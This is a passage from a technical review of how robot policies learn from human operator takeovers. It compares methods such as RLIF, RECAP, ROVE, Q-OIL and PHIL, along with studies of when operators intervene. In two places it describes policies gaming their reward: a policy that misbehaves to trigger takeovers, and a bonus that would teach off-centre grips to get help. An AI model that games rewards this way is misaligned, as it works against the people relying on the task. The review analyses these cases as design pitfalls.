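| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

Each figure averages the three skill levels. The pen scores are success rates in percent, and on the other tasks 100 is the score of a reference expert. The weakest operator scored about 10% on the pen task, but value-based takeovers by that operator produced a policy that succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 28.5% for HG-DAgger.

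The gap between the value-based and random columns is good evidence that the timing of takeovers matters. But random takeovers still gave a score of 90.9 on the hopper task, so timing was not the only source of information. The stored data began with 50 expert runs in which every reward was 0. Even when −1s fall at random on the robot's own steps, the robot can best avoid them by behaving like the expert runs, which may explain the high score.

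Another test made the operator's judgement worse. On the walker task, the team replaced Q_ref with value functions learned from weaker experts:

| Operator's skill | Q_ref from a 110% expert | From a 60% expert | From a 10% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 109.0 | 85.9 | 78.9 |
| Middle | 99.7 | 71.2 | 38.8 |
| Lowest | 102.9 | 66.8 | 33.6 |

An unskilled operator with excellent judgement gave a better policy (102.9) than a skilled one with poor judgement (78.9), although the second figure varied widely between runs. The walker results in the main comparison also came from the left-hand column, so the operator whom RLIF greatly outperformed there had an expert's judgement but a beginner's skill. Real operators may also have good judgement and little skill on some tasks, but a fleet's logs do not show how good anyone's judgement is.

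Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm, which learned from camera images and five imperfect demonstrations per task. In one task the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and in the other it hooked a folded cloth and pulled it open. The peg policy succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets. The cloth policy succeeded in 95% after seven rounds. The robot acted ten times a second and each episode lasted at most five seconds, so the −1 fell on the last tenth of a second before the person touched the controls, and the value function could spread it over at most 49 earlier steps. The bottle episode has six times as many steps as the longest of these episodes.

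### Penalising the action the operator overrode

LaND, EIL and RLIF all look for fault in what the robot did before the takeover. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, penalise what the robot would have done next. While the operator is in control, the software keeps running the policy and records the action a_n that it would have taken, next to the operator's action a_h. Training then fits the value function to +1 for the operator's action and −1 for the policy's, by minimising

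(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

These are "proxy" values because they stand in for a real reward. All recorded steps, including uncorrected ones, also go through the Bellman update with a reward of 0, which spreads the proxy values to states where the operator never acted. Half of every batch comes from the operator's steps, as in IWR.

If the operator's steps are given a reward of +1 and the overridden action −1, the Bellman update can use only the +1, because the robot never carried out the overridden action and the log has no next state for it. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the policy failed to learn the task, because it could earn the most reward by misbehaving until the operator took over. RLIF avoids this problem by putting its −1 on an action that the robot did carry out and giving the operator's steps no bonus.

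Peng and colleagues tested their method with real people supervising simulated cars. In MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic, training lasted 40,000 steps, of which a person drove 14,600. The policy then completed 86% of new routes. IWR completed 47% and HG-DAgger 5%, although people had driven more than 35,000 steps for each. Cloning 30,000 steps of human driving gave 7%, so this simulator was hard for imitation in general. The lead was smaller in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the success rates were 73% for Peng's method, 60% for IWR and 47% for HG-DAgger. The team reported no measure of variation for IWR and HG-DAgger, and repeated these experiments fewer times because the experiments needed people.

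Without the Bellman update, success in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%, so most of the benefit came from spreading the values beyond the takeovers. Success in CARLA fell from 73% to 20% when the policy chose its actions partly at random. Operators reported that the car swerved too suddenly for them to respond, which means the robot's jitter can spoil the timing of the labels. The method also assumes that operators are always attentive and demonstrate good actions.

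*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applies a version of the method to two real mobile robots. The robots learned to navigate safely and follow a person within 15 minutes, starting from scratch and without a reward.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends the comparison to future states. The method predicts the next L states that the robot would have reached by continuing with the overridden action, and trains the policy to prefer the operator's action to its own in each of them. The training therefore covers dangerous states that the operator prevented the robot from reaching. However, the method assumes that the operator would have made the same correction in all L states, which becomes less likely as L grows.

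### Small penalties alongside a task reward

In many robot tasks, someone can also mark whether an episode succeeded, so takeovers only have to show which steps caused problems. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses both signals to train a network that adds small corrections to the actions of a fixed cloned policy. Success earns a reward of 10 and failure −2. The last step before a takeover is penalized by 0.05, the one before it by 0.03 and the one before that by 0.018, because it is less certain that earlier steps caused the problem. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so these penalties total at most 0.2.

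Even so, the penalty made a clear difference on a peg task. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% and had not settled after 30 minutes, and the operator had to take over throughout. Without the loss that trains the robot to copy the operator's corrections, success was only 20%. Iavorskaia and colleagues ran this ablation only on the peg task, the easiest of their five.

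*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang et al., 2026) argues against putting takeovers in the reward, because they partly reflect an operator's habits and attention, which a Bellman update would spread through the whole value function. Its method, WHIRL, trains a separate predictor of whether the operator will be in control at the next step, much as LaND does. The predicted probability lowers an action's score during policy training but never enters the value function. This limits how far the predictor's errors can spread, but habit still influences the policy, which learns to avoid whatever the operator tended to interrupt.

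On five tasks with a 16-joint robot hand, WHIRL's success rate was 15 to 30 percentage points higher than that of a similar method without the predictive model. Each result comes from one training run and one operator, who knew which method was running. When the team switched off only the takeover penalty, takeovers took longer to disappear on the two tasks they tested. They did not report success rates for that version, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the higher success rate.

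### Where the blame falls in the example log

In the bottle example, the slip runs from step 170 to 199 and the operator is in control from step 200 to 239. The table shows the labels each method would attach, assuming a 15-step window for EIL and a 15-step horizon for LaND.

| Method | Slip, steps 170–184 | Slip, steps 185–199 | Operator, steps 200–239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaND | No disengagement within the horizon | Disengagement ahead, from step 186 | Disengaged |
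| EIL | Acceptable | Bad, all equally | Copy the operator |
| RLIF | 0 | −1 at step 199, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Proxy value propagation | No label | No label | +1 for the operator's action, −1 for the policy's |
| Res-HIL | No penalty | −0.018, −0.03 and −0.05 at steps 197 to 199 | Copy the operator |
| WHIRL | No takeover next | Takeover next, at step 199 only | Takeover next, until step 238 |

None of the methods labels the off-centre grip at step 170 directly, but RLIF can still penalise it through the Bellman update. If the value function learned from this episode alone, with γ = 0.99, step 199 would have a value of −1, step 185 about −0.87 and step 170 about −0.75. But step 169, when the robot was still working normally, would have a value of about −0.74, almost the same as the start of the slip at step 170.

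RLIF needs other episodes to distinguish a firm grip from a loose one. If firmly gripped bottles usually reach the crate without a takeover, the value of states like step 169 rises towards 0, while the value of a loose grip stays low. RLIF can therefore find the start of an error that began before any of the windows, provided the log has enough comparable episodes and the camera images show the difference. LaND makes a similar comparison, but only within its horizon. EIL instead treats steps 170 to 184 as examples of acceptable behaviour.

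Proxy value propagation gives the opposite result for the steps before the takeover. The best action at step 200 is the operator's, with a value of +1, so the Bellman update moves the value of step 199 towards γ × 1 = 0.99. The action that led straight into the takeover gets a high value, and the −1 falls on the actions the policy would have taken afterwards, when the bottle was already slipping. In WHIRL, 39 of the 40 steps with a takeover label come from the operator's recovery and only one from the slip that made it necessary, so the predictor learns mainly what a recovery looks like.

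## Are the operator's own actions good examples to copy?

HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius train the policy to copy the operator, which only makes sense if the operator's actions are good. An operator who saves the task may still hesitate, overshoot or work slowly, and the policy learns those habits too. Newer methods estimate how much each action helped, or compare it with what the policy would have done at the same moment. RECAP, the best-known of them, estimates how much the robot's actions helped but treats all of the operator's actions as good.

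### RECAP: every correction gets a good mark

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train a VLA of the same name. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an operator who can take over, and a person labels each episode as a success or failure. Every step before the end has a reward of −1, and a failed episode ends with a large extra penalty. In a successful episode, the rewards from any step to the end add up to minus the number of steps left. A value function V learns to predict the total reward remaining from the camera images and the instruction.

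The advantage of an action measures whether the next N steps went better or worse than V expected:

A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t).

Suppose that in the bottle example V's estimate of the steps remaining is 130 at step 170, when the gripper closes off-centre, and 150 at step 180, when the slip has become visible. The advantage over those ten steps is −10 − 150 + 130 = −30, because the robot used ten steps and ended 20 steps further from the finish.

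During training, each action comes with a text mark, which is "Advantage: positive" if A exceeds a threshold set for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to produce both kinds of action, each under its own mark, and at run time it always receives the positive mark. Poor steps can therefore stay in the data under the negative mark, whereas Sirius could only drop them or reduce their weight.

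Amin and colleagues mark all operator corrections positive, whatever their estimated advantage. If the operator in the bottle example spent the first ten steps of the takeover fumbling for a grip, and the job got no closer to completion, those steps would have an advantage of −10. The policy would still learn them as positive examples.

Amin and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the operator's corrections as good examples, assuming that experts always provide good corrections. But they also note that a takeover disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts' corrections may be inconsistent or fail to improve subtler qualities such as speed. In the conference version of *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) add that they could have marked each correction by its estimated advantage but chose not to. They list this among the choices that worked in practice but may not be the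 best.

Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry.

But much of this improvement did not depend on corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 runs without takeovers raised throughput by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 runs, again without takeovers, it succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly included corrections in 360 of the 960 runs in each round. Its throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. None of these comparisons varies how corrections are marked, so they cannot show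 whether the positive mark helps or hurts.

Others have adopted the rule anyway. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for retail work, sets the threshold so that 40% of the data count as positive, but marks every human correction positive regardless of the threshold.

### ROVE: operators need time to adapt

Humanoids are a hard test for that rule because the operator has a whole body to control. In *ROVE* (2026), a team led by XPENG Robotics trained a humanoid to erase handwriting from a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. The operator wears a headset and steers the robot through motion capture. A supervisor who sees a likely failure pauses the policy. The operator then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor hands over control. The match is imperfect, and the operator cannot feel what the robot touches. Even skilled operators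 often begin by hesitating, pulling the hand back or continuing the motion that was failing.

ROVE calls this period the adaptation stage. It ends, and the recovery stage begins, when the operator starts to make sustained progress. The rewards resemble RECAP's, but with an added penalty of −500 at the end of adaptation, the same as for a failed episode. This penalty lowers the value of the states before it, so the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling don't get credit for the eventual success of a rescued episode. The recovery steps come after the penalty and keep their higher values.

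The value function is also deliberately optimistic. An ordinary one estimates the average outcome from a state, and clumsy corrections pull that average down, so a mediocre correction can look better than average. ROVE's training loss is

|τ − 1{V̂ < V}| · (V̂ − V)²,

where V is the current estimate and V̂ is the rewards over the next 16 steps plus the estimated value after them. The term 1{V̂ < V} is 1 if the outcome was worse than estimated and 0 if it was better. With τ = 0.7, better outcomes get a weight of 0.7 and worse ones 0.3. The estimate moves towards the better recoveries in the data, and a mediocre correction then falls short of it. Operator steps receive a positive mark only if they pass the same test as the robot's steps, which is an advantage in the top 30%.

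Because this function scores states rather than actions, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The team recorded 180 of these videos for each task, half of them failures, to add more half-finished and nearly failed attempts to the training data.

Over three rounds of collection and retraining, success rose from 9 to 16 of 20 trials on the whiteboard task and from 17 to 26 of 30 on the toaster task. HG-DAgger used the same kind of takeover data but copied every operator action. It did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, which is direct evidence that copying corrections can do harm. Under HG-DAgger, the robot often hesitated, much as the operators had.

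RECAP also trailed ROVE on average, but that comparison is less informative about the forced marks because the team's version of RECAP marked operator steps positive only after the adaptation stage and trained its value function differently. The evidence on where to place the penalty is also weak. In a version with a longer, 50-step horizon, moving the penalty from the end of adaptation to the start of the takeover cut success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials in 20.

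ROVE depends on identifying when the operator had adapted, which the control flag in a fleet log does not show. The team argues that this boundary need not be exact. A late boundary loses a few good training steps, while an early one lets fumbling into the recovery data, where the optimistic value function can amplify it. Yu and colleagues discard the start of every takeover, which is a cruder way to err on the late side.

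### Q-OIL: a bonus that stays on the operator's steps

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that real operators' corrections were helpful but far from optimal, so they use the corrections as hints about where the robot should explore. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus b (0.025 in most experiments) for each step under the operator's control.

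A bonus like this can backfire because the Bellman update passes it back to earlier steps. Suppose a single value function learned from the bottle episode alone, with a task reward of 1 at the last step and γ = 0.99. The bonuses on the operator's 40 steps would add about 0.82 to the value of step 199, the robot's last step before the takeover, and 0.61 to the value of the off-centre grip at step 170. The task reward would add only 0.37 to the value of step 199. The policy would learn to grip off-centre to get help. Peng and colleagues met the same problem when they rewarded operator steps.

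Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, or critics. Their training targets are

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′),
Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in the next state s′. Both targets look ahead with Q_task, which never contains a bonus. The optimistic critic Q_opt therefore adds 0.025 to the operator's action at step 200 and nothing to the robot's at step 199. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt, and a cloning term with a weight of about 0.1 also pulls it towards the operator's actions.

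As the robot improves and takeovers become rarer, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the stored data, and Q_opt approaches Q_task. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus therefore leaves no lasting bias towards imperfect corrections. But the cloning term has a fixed weight, so it does not fade in the same way.

Keeping the two critics separate was essential. In a small navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus over every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. In simulated robot tasks, success with two critics stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but success with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

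On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the baselines', with almost 30% less human effort. The team also used Q-OIL to train small corrections to a frozen VLA on a two-armed robot. The baseline in that test combined reinforcement learning with cloning of the operator's steps, so Q-OIL differed from it only in the bonus and the extra critic.

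| Two-armed task | Measure | Baseline | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack's side pocket | Full successes | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| | Training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Full successes | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| | Training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Chance in the test trials could explain the coffee result, but the backpack result is too large for that. On the backpack task, both methods learned to pick up the bottle, and the difference came from the harder step of stretching the pocket and inserting the bottle. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the bonus helped the robot practise near the operator's solution until it found its own.

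### PHIL: comparing the correction with the policy's proposal

PHIL, the method in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), makes the weaker assumption that the operator's actions were better than what the policy was about to do from the same state.

Every 10 steps, the policy predicts the next 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of movement. A headset draws the predicted path in the operator's view of the workspace, so the operator can take over before a bad movement begins. During the takeover, the policy keeps making predictions, but the robot does not carry them out. PHIL pairs each of these rejected predictions, A⁻, with the 30 actions the robot performed from that moment on, A⁺. When the operator lets go, the latest prediction on display counts as accepted, so PHIL leaves it out.

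In the bottle example, the policy would make predictions at steps 200, 210, 220 and 230 while the operator was in control. The last prediction counts as accepted, which leaves three pairs. The third pair covers steps 220 to 249, so its "operator" side ends with ten steps that the policy performed after regaining control.

Let ℓ(A) be the policy's ordinary imitation loss on a sequence of actions, which is low if the policy is likely to produce that sequence. Training on a pair minimises

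−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. If the policy favours neither sequence, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and it falls as the policy comes to favour the operator's. A second term continues to clone the original demonstrations.

Like PHIL, the method of Peng and colleagues uses the action that the operator overrode, but PHIL needs no value function. The action preference optimisation of Xia and colleagues also differs from PHIL. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it labels corrections as desirable and the policy's preceding actions as undesirable, without pairing actions taken under identical conditions.

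Averaged over four real tasks and three amounts of demonstration data, a policy trained with PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of trials, against 44.0% with HG-DAgger. With X-VLA, a pretrained VLA, the averages over three tasks were 76.9% and 57.8%. These figures combine two changes, because HG-DAgger learned from ordinary takeovers without the preview. Jiang and colleagues separated the changes in a further test with few demonstrations and five episodes of corrections:

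| Takeovers in the training data | Copying (HG-DAgger) | Comparing (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three episodes without, two with | 52% | 12% |

Each figure averages four tasks with 25 trials per task. The policy before any corrections averaged 16%.

Comparing beat copying only when all the takeovers came with a preview. With ordinary takeovers, comparing did worse on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. On the mixed data, comparing left the policy worse than before, while copying did nearly as well as PHIL at its best. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this drop, and with only five episodes, a few odd takeovers could have a large effect.

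The preview probably matters because an operator who takes over after seeing the predicted path has judged that path and rejected it. Without a preview, the operator reacts to what the robot has already done. The policy's next proposal might have been a good recovery, but PHIL would still train the policy to avoid it.

The preview also made the corrections better to copy, in that the cloned policies made fewer recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes for policies cloned from ordinary takeovers, compared with 21 for policies cloned from takeovers with a preview.

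### When is copying good enough?

Copying an operator's corrections works better if somebody removes the bad ones first. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, tested this in simulation with a π0.5 policy and one operator. The software restored the robot to moments around the start of its failures, and the operator took over from there. If an attempt failed, the operator tried again from the same moment, so all 2,320 corrections used for training were successful. Because the software chose when each takeover began, the test measures the quality of the corrections separately from the operator's timing.

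Li and colleagues then restarted each policy from new failures. The policy trained to copy the corrections recovered in 51.9% of trials, compared with 22.5% for one trained for the same number of updates on the old demonstrations. A third policy, which also learned from failed runs and used a value function to weight the data, recovered in 53.5%. Its lead of 1.5 points (before rounding) over the policy that copied corrections is well within the margin of error.

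A value function may have had little to add once the failed attempts were removed. This one was also unreliable, giving steps from the failing runs an average weight of 5.63 and steps from successful recoveries 1.54, the reverse of what Li and colleagues had required of it in advance. *SimPT* (2026) warns of a related weakness in RECAP, where noisy value estimates can produce misleading advantages in unfamiliar states. Takeovers often happen in such states.

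Copying even successful corrections made the policy worse from normal starting positions, where its success rate fell from 43.9% to 14.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the operator's slow commands. The policy copied their pace, and most trials ran out of time. When half of the training data came from the original demonstrations, success from normal starts was 27.5%, but recovery from failures fell to 45.3%. Each result comes from one training run.

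Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of simulated operators on three tasks. When the operator always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive with the other methods. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators, who succeeded about half the time.

Copying the operator's corrections is justified when the operator can do the task well through the available controls and someone removes the failed attempts and the fumbling at the start. The training data also need enough ordinary demonstrations to preserve the robot's normal behaviour, and the policy should be tested from normal starts as well as from failures. The same conditions apply to RECAP, because it marks every correction as positive and so also treats each one as something to imitate.

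If the quality of corrections varies a lot, as it did on the humanoid, it is better to relabel them with a value function, provided the function was trained on enough recoveries and failures to tell them apart. A simple check is whether it rates successful recoveries above the steps that led to failure. The value function in *FailPoint-X* failed this check. Q-OIL's bonus is an alternative when the robot can keep practising with a task reward.

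Comparing the operator's action with the policy's proposal is justified when the operator saw the proposal and took over because of it. The fleet logs described earlier do not record what the policy proposed during a takeover. Running the old policy on the stored images could reconstruct the proposals, but the operators would never have seen them, and PHIL did no better than copying on takeovers where the operator had not seen the proposal.

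## When do people take over, and how much do operators differ?

A method that learns from the timing of takeovers has to assume something about why people take over. EIL and RLIF both assume that people react to what the robot is doing at that moment, and that every operator has the same threshold for intervening. Studies of real operators give reason to doubt both assumptions.

### Takeovers follow lost progress

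Teegavarapu and colleagues studied real takeovers before designing Q-OIL. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while the arm learned by reinforcement learning. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 steps, and the participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

Because the tasks were simulated, the team could also train a near-optimal policy for each one and use value functions Q* and V* to judge everyone's actions. V* measures how close the robot is to finishing. If the best policy needs d more steps, V* is about γ^d, so it rises towards 1 as the robot nears the goal.

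Recent progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for all eight participants and all three tasks. Progress here is the change in value over the last k steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}). In the plotted examples, people took over after the value had levelled off or fallen. The ratio between the value of the robot's action and the value of the best available action was almost the same whether or not anyone took over, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

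This affects which steps a method should penalize. RLIF places its whole penalty on the last step before the takeover, but in these data that action was about as good as any other. EIL and Sirius mark a run of steps, which is closer to what the participants seem to have reacted to.

The study's protocol may explain part of the result. Participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so a link between takeovers and progress is expected. The study was also small, and every episode of a task began with the arm in the same pose and the goal in the same place. It used a simulator, where nothing could break. On a real robot, people may take over because of a single dangerous movement, and those takeovers would fit the older theory better.

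### How much better were the operators' actions?

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the same value functions to judge the corrections. The operator's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. PHIL and proxy value propagation both train the policy to prefer the operator's action every time. By this measure, that preference would be wrong for nearly half of the corrections made by the participant with the lowest percentage.

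The corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations. An operator's action during a takeover left a path to the goal that was, on average, 3.16 times as long as the path the best action would have left. For demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from finishing the task than when the operator took control.

Some of this gap may reflect a different approach to the task rather than a lack of skill. By the end of training, the policy often preferred a different action from the operator's, although both completed the task in about 70% to 80% of attempts. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the two had settled on different solutions. For example, one might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right.

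### Three models of the decision

The simplest model is a threshold on the current action. For their simulated driver, Spencer and colleagues used the rule

take over if Q_E(s, a) > B_E,

where Q_E is the driver's own cost function and B_E is the driver's threshold. The driver keeps control until the cost falls below B_E again. RLIF's model belongs to the same family.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add what the operator expects the robot to do and how much effort a takeover costs. An operator usually cannot see the robot's next action in advance and has to guess it. Someone who sees an arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter takes over because they expect a collision. They would be less likely to do so if the jar were plastic. The model is a probit, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices:

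P(takeover | s, a_h) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E_{a′∼π̂}[Q(s, a′)] − c ).

Here a_h is the action the operator would take, and π̂ is the operator's mental model of the robot. The expectation E averages over the actions a′ that the operator thinks the robot might take. The constant c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the operator's action looks better by 2 units and c is 1, the probability of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84%. If an awkward interface raises c to 3, the probability drops to Φ(−1), or 16%, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

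A fleet's log contains neither Q nor π̂. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore assume that an operator's probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its Q value. The difference between two Q values then equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the two actions under the operator's policy, so the formula no longer needs Q. They train two networks together, one for the robot's new policy, which stands in for the operator's, and one for the mental model. Half of the loss measures how well the policy copies the operator. The other half measures how well the networks predict whether a takeover happens at each step, so steps without a takeover also shape the policy.

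Q-OIL's model ignores the current action and uses recent history:

P(takeover at t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ,
P(takeover at t) = β otherwise.

If the value has risen by less than δ over the last k steps, progress counts as stalled and a takeover has probability α. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted k and δ to their participants' takeovers, using the same settings for every person and task. The best fit was k = 9 and δ = −0.158.

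Since δ is negative, the value has to fall before progress counts as stalled. With γ = 0.99, a fall from 0.5 to 0.342 means the robot has gone from about 69 steps from the goal to about 107. The fitted model therefore describes takeovers after a setback better than takeovers by people who lose patience with a robot that is standing still.

### Do the models match real people?

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks. With data from 15 episodes, it beat or tied with HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF on all of them. But the simulated operators took over according to MILE's own formula, so the method's assumption about when operators take over was correct by design.

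The tests with people are more informative. In one, a real robot arm tried to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole while a person with a game controller was ready to take over. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while the imitation methods improved little. In another study, ten people supervised the same task, and MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on takeovers from earlier rounds. It also beat the rule of always predicting no takeover, but that rule is easy to beat when people intervene 30% to 40% of the time.

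Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state. A person may instead wait to see whether the robot recovers, which is closer to what Teegavarapu and colleagues observed. In their model, Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that the operator's expectations of the robot are accurate.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the progress model with a rule based on the current action and with random guesses made at the true takeover rate. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

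| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen, and it missed about two in five actual takeovers. The paper says that both tuning and testing used held-out human data. If they used the same data, the progress model's scores are somewhat too high.

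Researchers use these models mainly to test learning methods without recruiting people, so simulated operators should at least favour the same methods as real ones. Four people each supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total, and the team ranked the methods by final success. It then repeated the training with each type of simulated operator. The progress model produced the same ranking as the real people (a rank correlation of 1.0), which a random ordering of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of doing. Rankings from the other models matched less closely. The current-action model favoured HG-DAgger, and random takeovers favoured HIL, which adds the operator's steps to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning.

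This is good evidence for the progress model, but it comes from two tasks and four people. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so their relative order may depend on tiny differences. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not include MILE's model in either test, so the results don't show whether it would rank the methods correctly.

The result also casts doubt on older comparisons. RLIF's large lead over HG-DAgger in its own simulations came from operators who followed a current-action rule. With real people and only 8,000 to 12,000 training steps, HG-DAgger made some progress and RLIF did not.

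### One person's timing varies

Even a single operator does not have a fixed threshold for taking over. For *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a VLA failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. Over half of the marks differed by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, and 13% of their marks differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, which is longer than Sirius's pre-takeover window of about two seconds.

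The operators marked videos rather than holding the controls, so the figures may not apply exactly to live supervision. After the first viewing, they knew how each video ended, so they may have marked the failure earlier the next time. Some of the spread may also come from slow or uneven reactions rather than a change of mind.

### Operators with different experience

Comparing people's thresholds for taking over requires showing them the same robot behaviour. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. The researchers used recordings so that everyone saw an identical run until they intervened.

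The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the 5 experienced operators. Both of the more experienced groups waited until closer to the point where the robot became permanently stuck. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people who know the robot give it more time to recover by itself. If so, the steps before a novice's takeover include more behaviour that the robot could have recovered from.

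The recordings rule out differences in the robot as an explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, because the experienced group was small and the statistical test treated each person's four runs as independent. The choice of tunnel affected timing more than experience did, so an operator's threshold varies with the environment.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared three operators, who had different amounts of experience, on a real arm that hung mugs on a rack. Each operator supervised 25 episodes in each of three rounds, with separate training histories. The paper reports the share of the robot's running time that each operator spent in control, cumulative across rounds. The table's last column is an estimate that assumes all rounds were equally long.

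| Operator | Round 1 | Rounds 1–3 together | Rounds 2–3, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% | 13% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% | 14% |

Round 1 gives the fairest comparison, because after that each operator supervised a different policy. The second operator was in control for more than twice as long as either of the others in that round, but the estimated difference had almost disappeared by the later rounds. The second operator may have become faster or more patient, or their policy may have improved more because they gave it more corrections.

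The share of time in control also combines how often a person takes over with how long each takeover lasts, so someone who rarely takes over but works slowly can have the same share as someone who takes over often and briefly. The effort c in MILE's formula was low for all three, because Ai and colleagues built controls that follow the robot's movements and hand over control as soon as the operator touches the grip. Switching a fleet to such an interface could increase takeovers without any change in the robots.

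### A more skilled robot gets less patience

A robot's track record can also change people's threshold for intervening. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right place if it was heading for the wrong one. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of its 64 trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

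The team also varied how the arm moved. "Predictable" movements took the shortest route, "legible" ones exaggerated their direction so an observer could guess the goal early, and "illegible" ones at first headed somewhere else. The type of movement had no clear effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting.

People corrected the skilled robot earlier than the unskilled one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and correct it later. When the robots moved predictably, people stepped in with 14.2% of the planned path left for the skilled robot and 4.6% for the unskilled one. For legible movements, the figures were 16.1% and 4.4%. People also corrected the skilled robot in 9.8% of the trials in which it was about to succeed, compared with 2.0% for the unskilled robot. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a skilled robot and react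 to any sign that it may fall short, while they give an unskilled one the benefit of the doubt.

If operators become stricter as a policy improves, the number of takeovers will fall more slowly than the number of errors. But the study compared different people, so it does not show that anyone's threshold changed over time. The rate of unnecessary corrections also varied widely among participants who saw the skilled robot, so a few very strict ones may account for much of the average.

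It is unclear whether people missed the skilled or the unskilled robot's errors more often, because the rates that Wang and colleagues report conflict with the counts in their appendix. They report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the unskilled robot's errors and 2.8% of the skilled robot's. But the appendix lists 539 corrections in the skilled robot's 1,920 trials. The robot was due to succeed in 1,440 of these trials, so a 9.8% rate of unnecessary corrections implies about 142 of them. That leaves about 397 corrections for 480 errors, so people missed about 17%. The same calculation for the unskilled robot, with 1,411 corrections, gives about 3%.

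### How thresholds affect training

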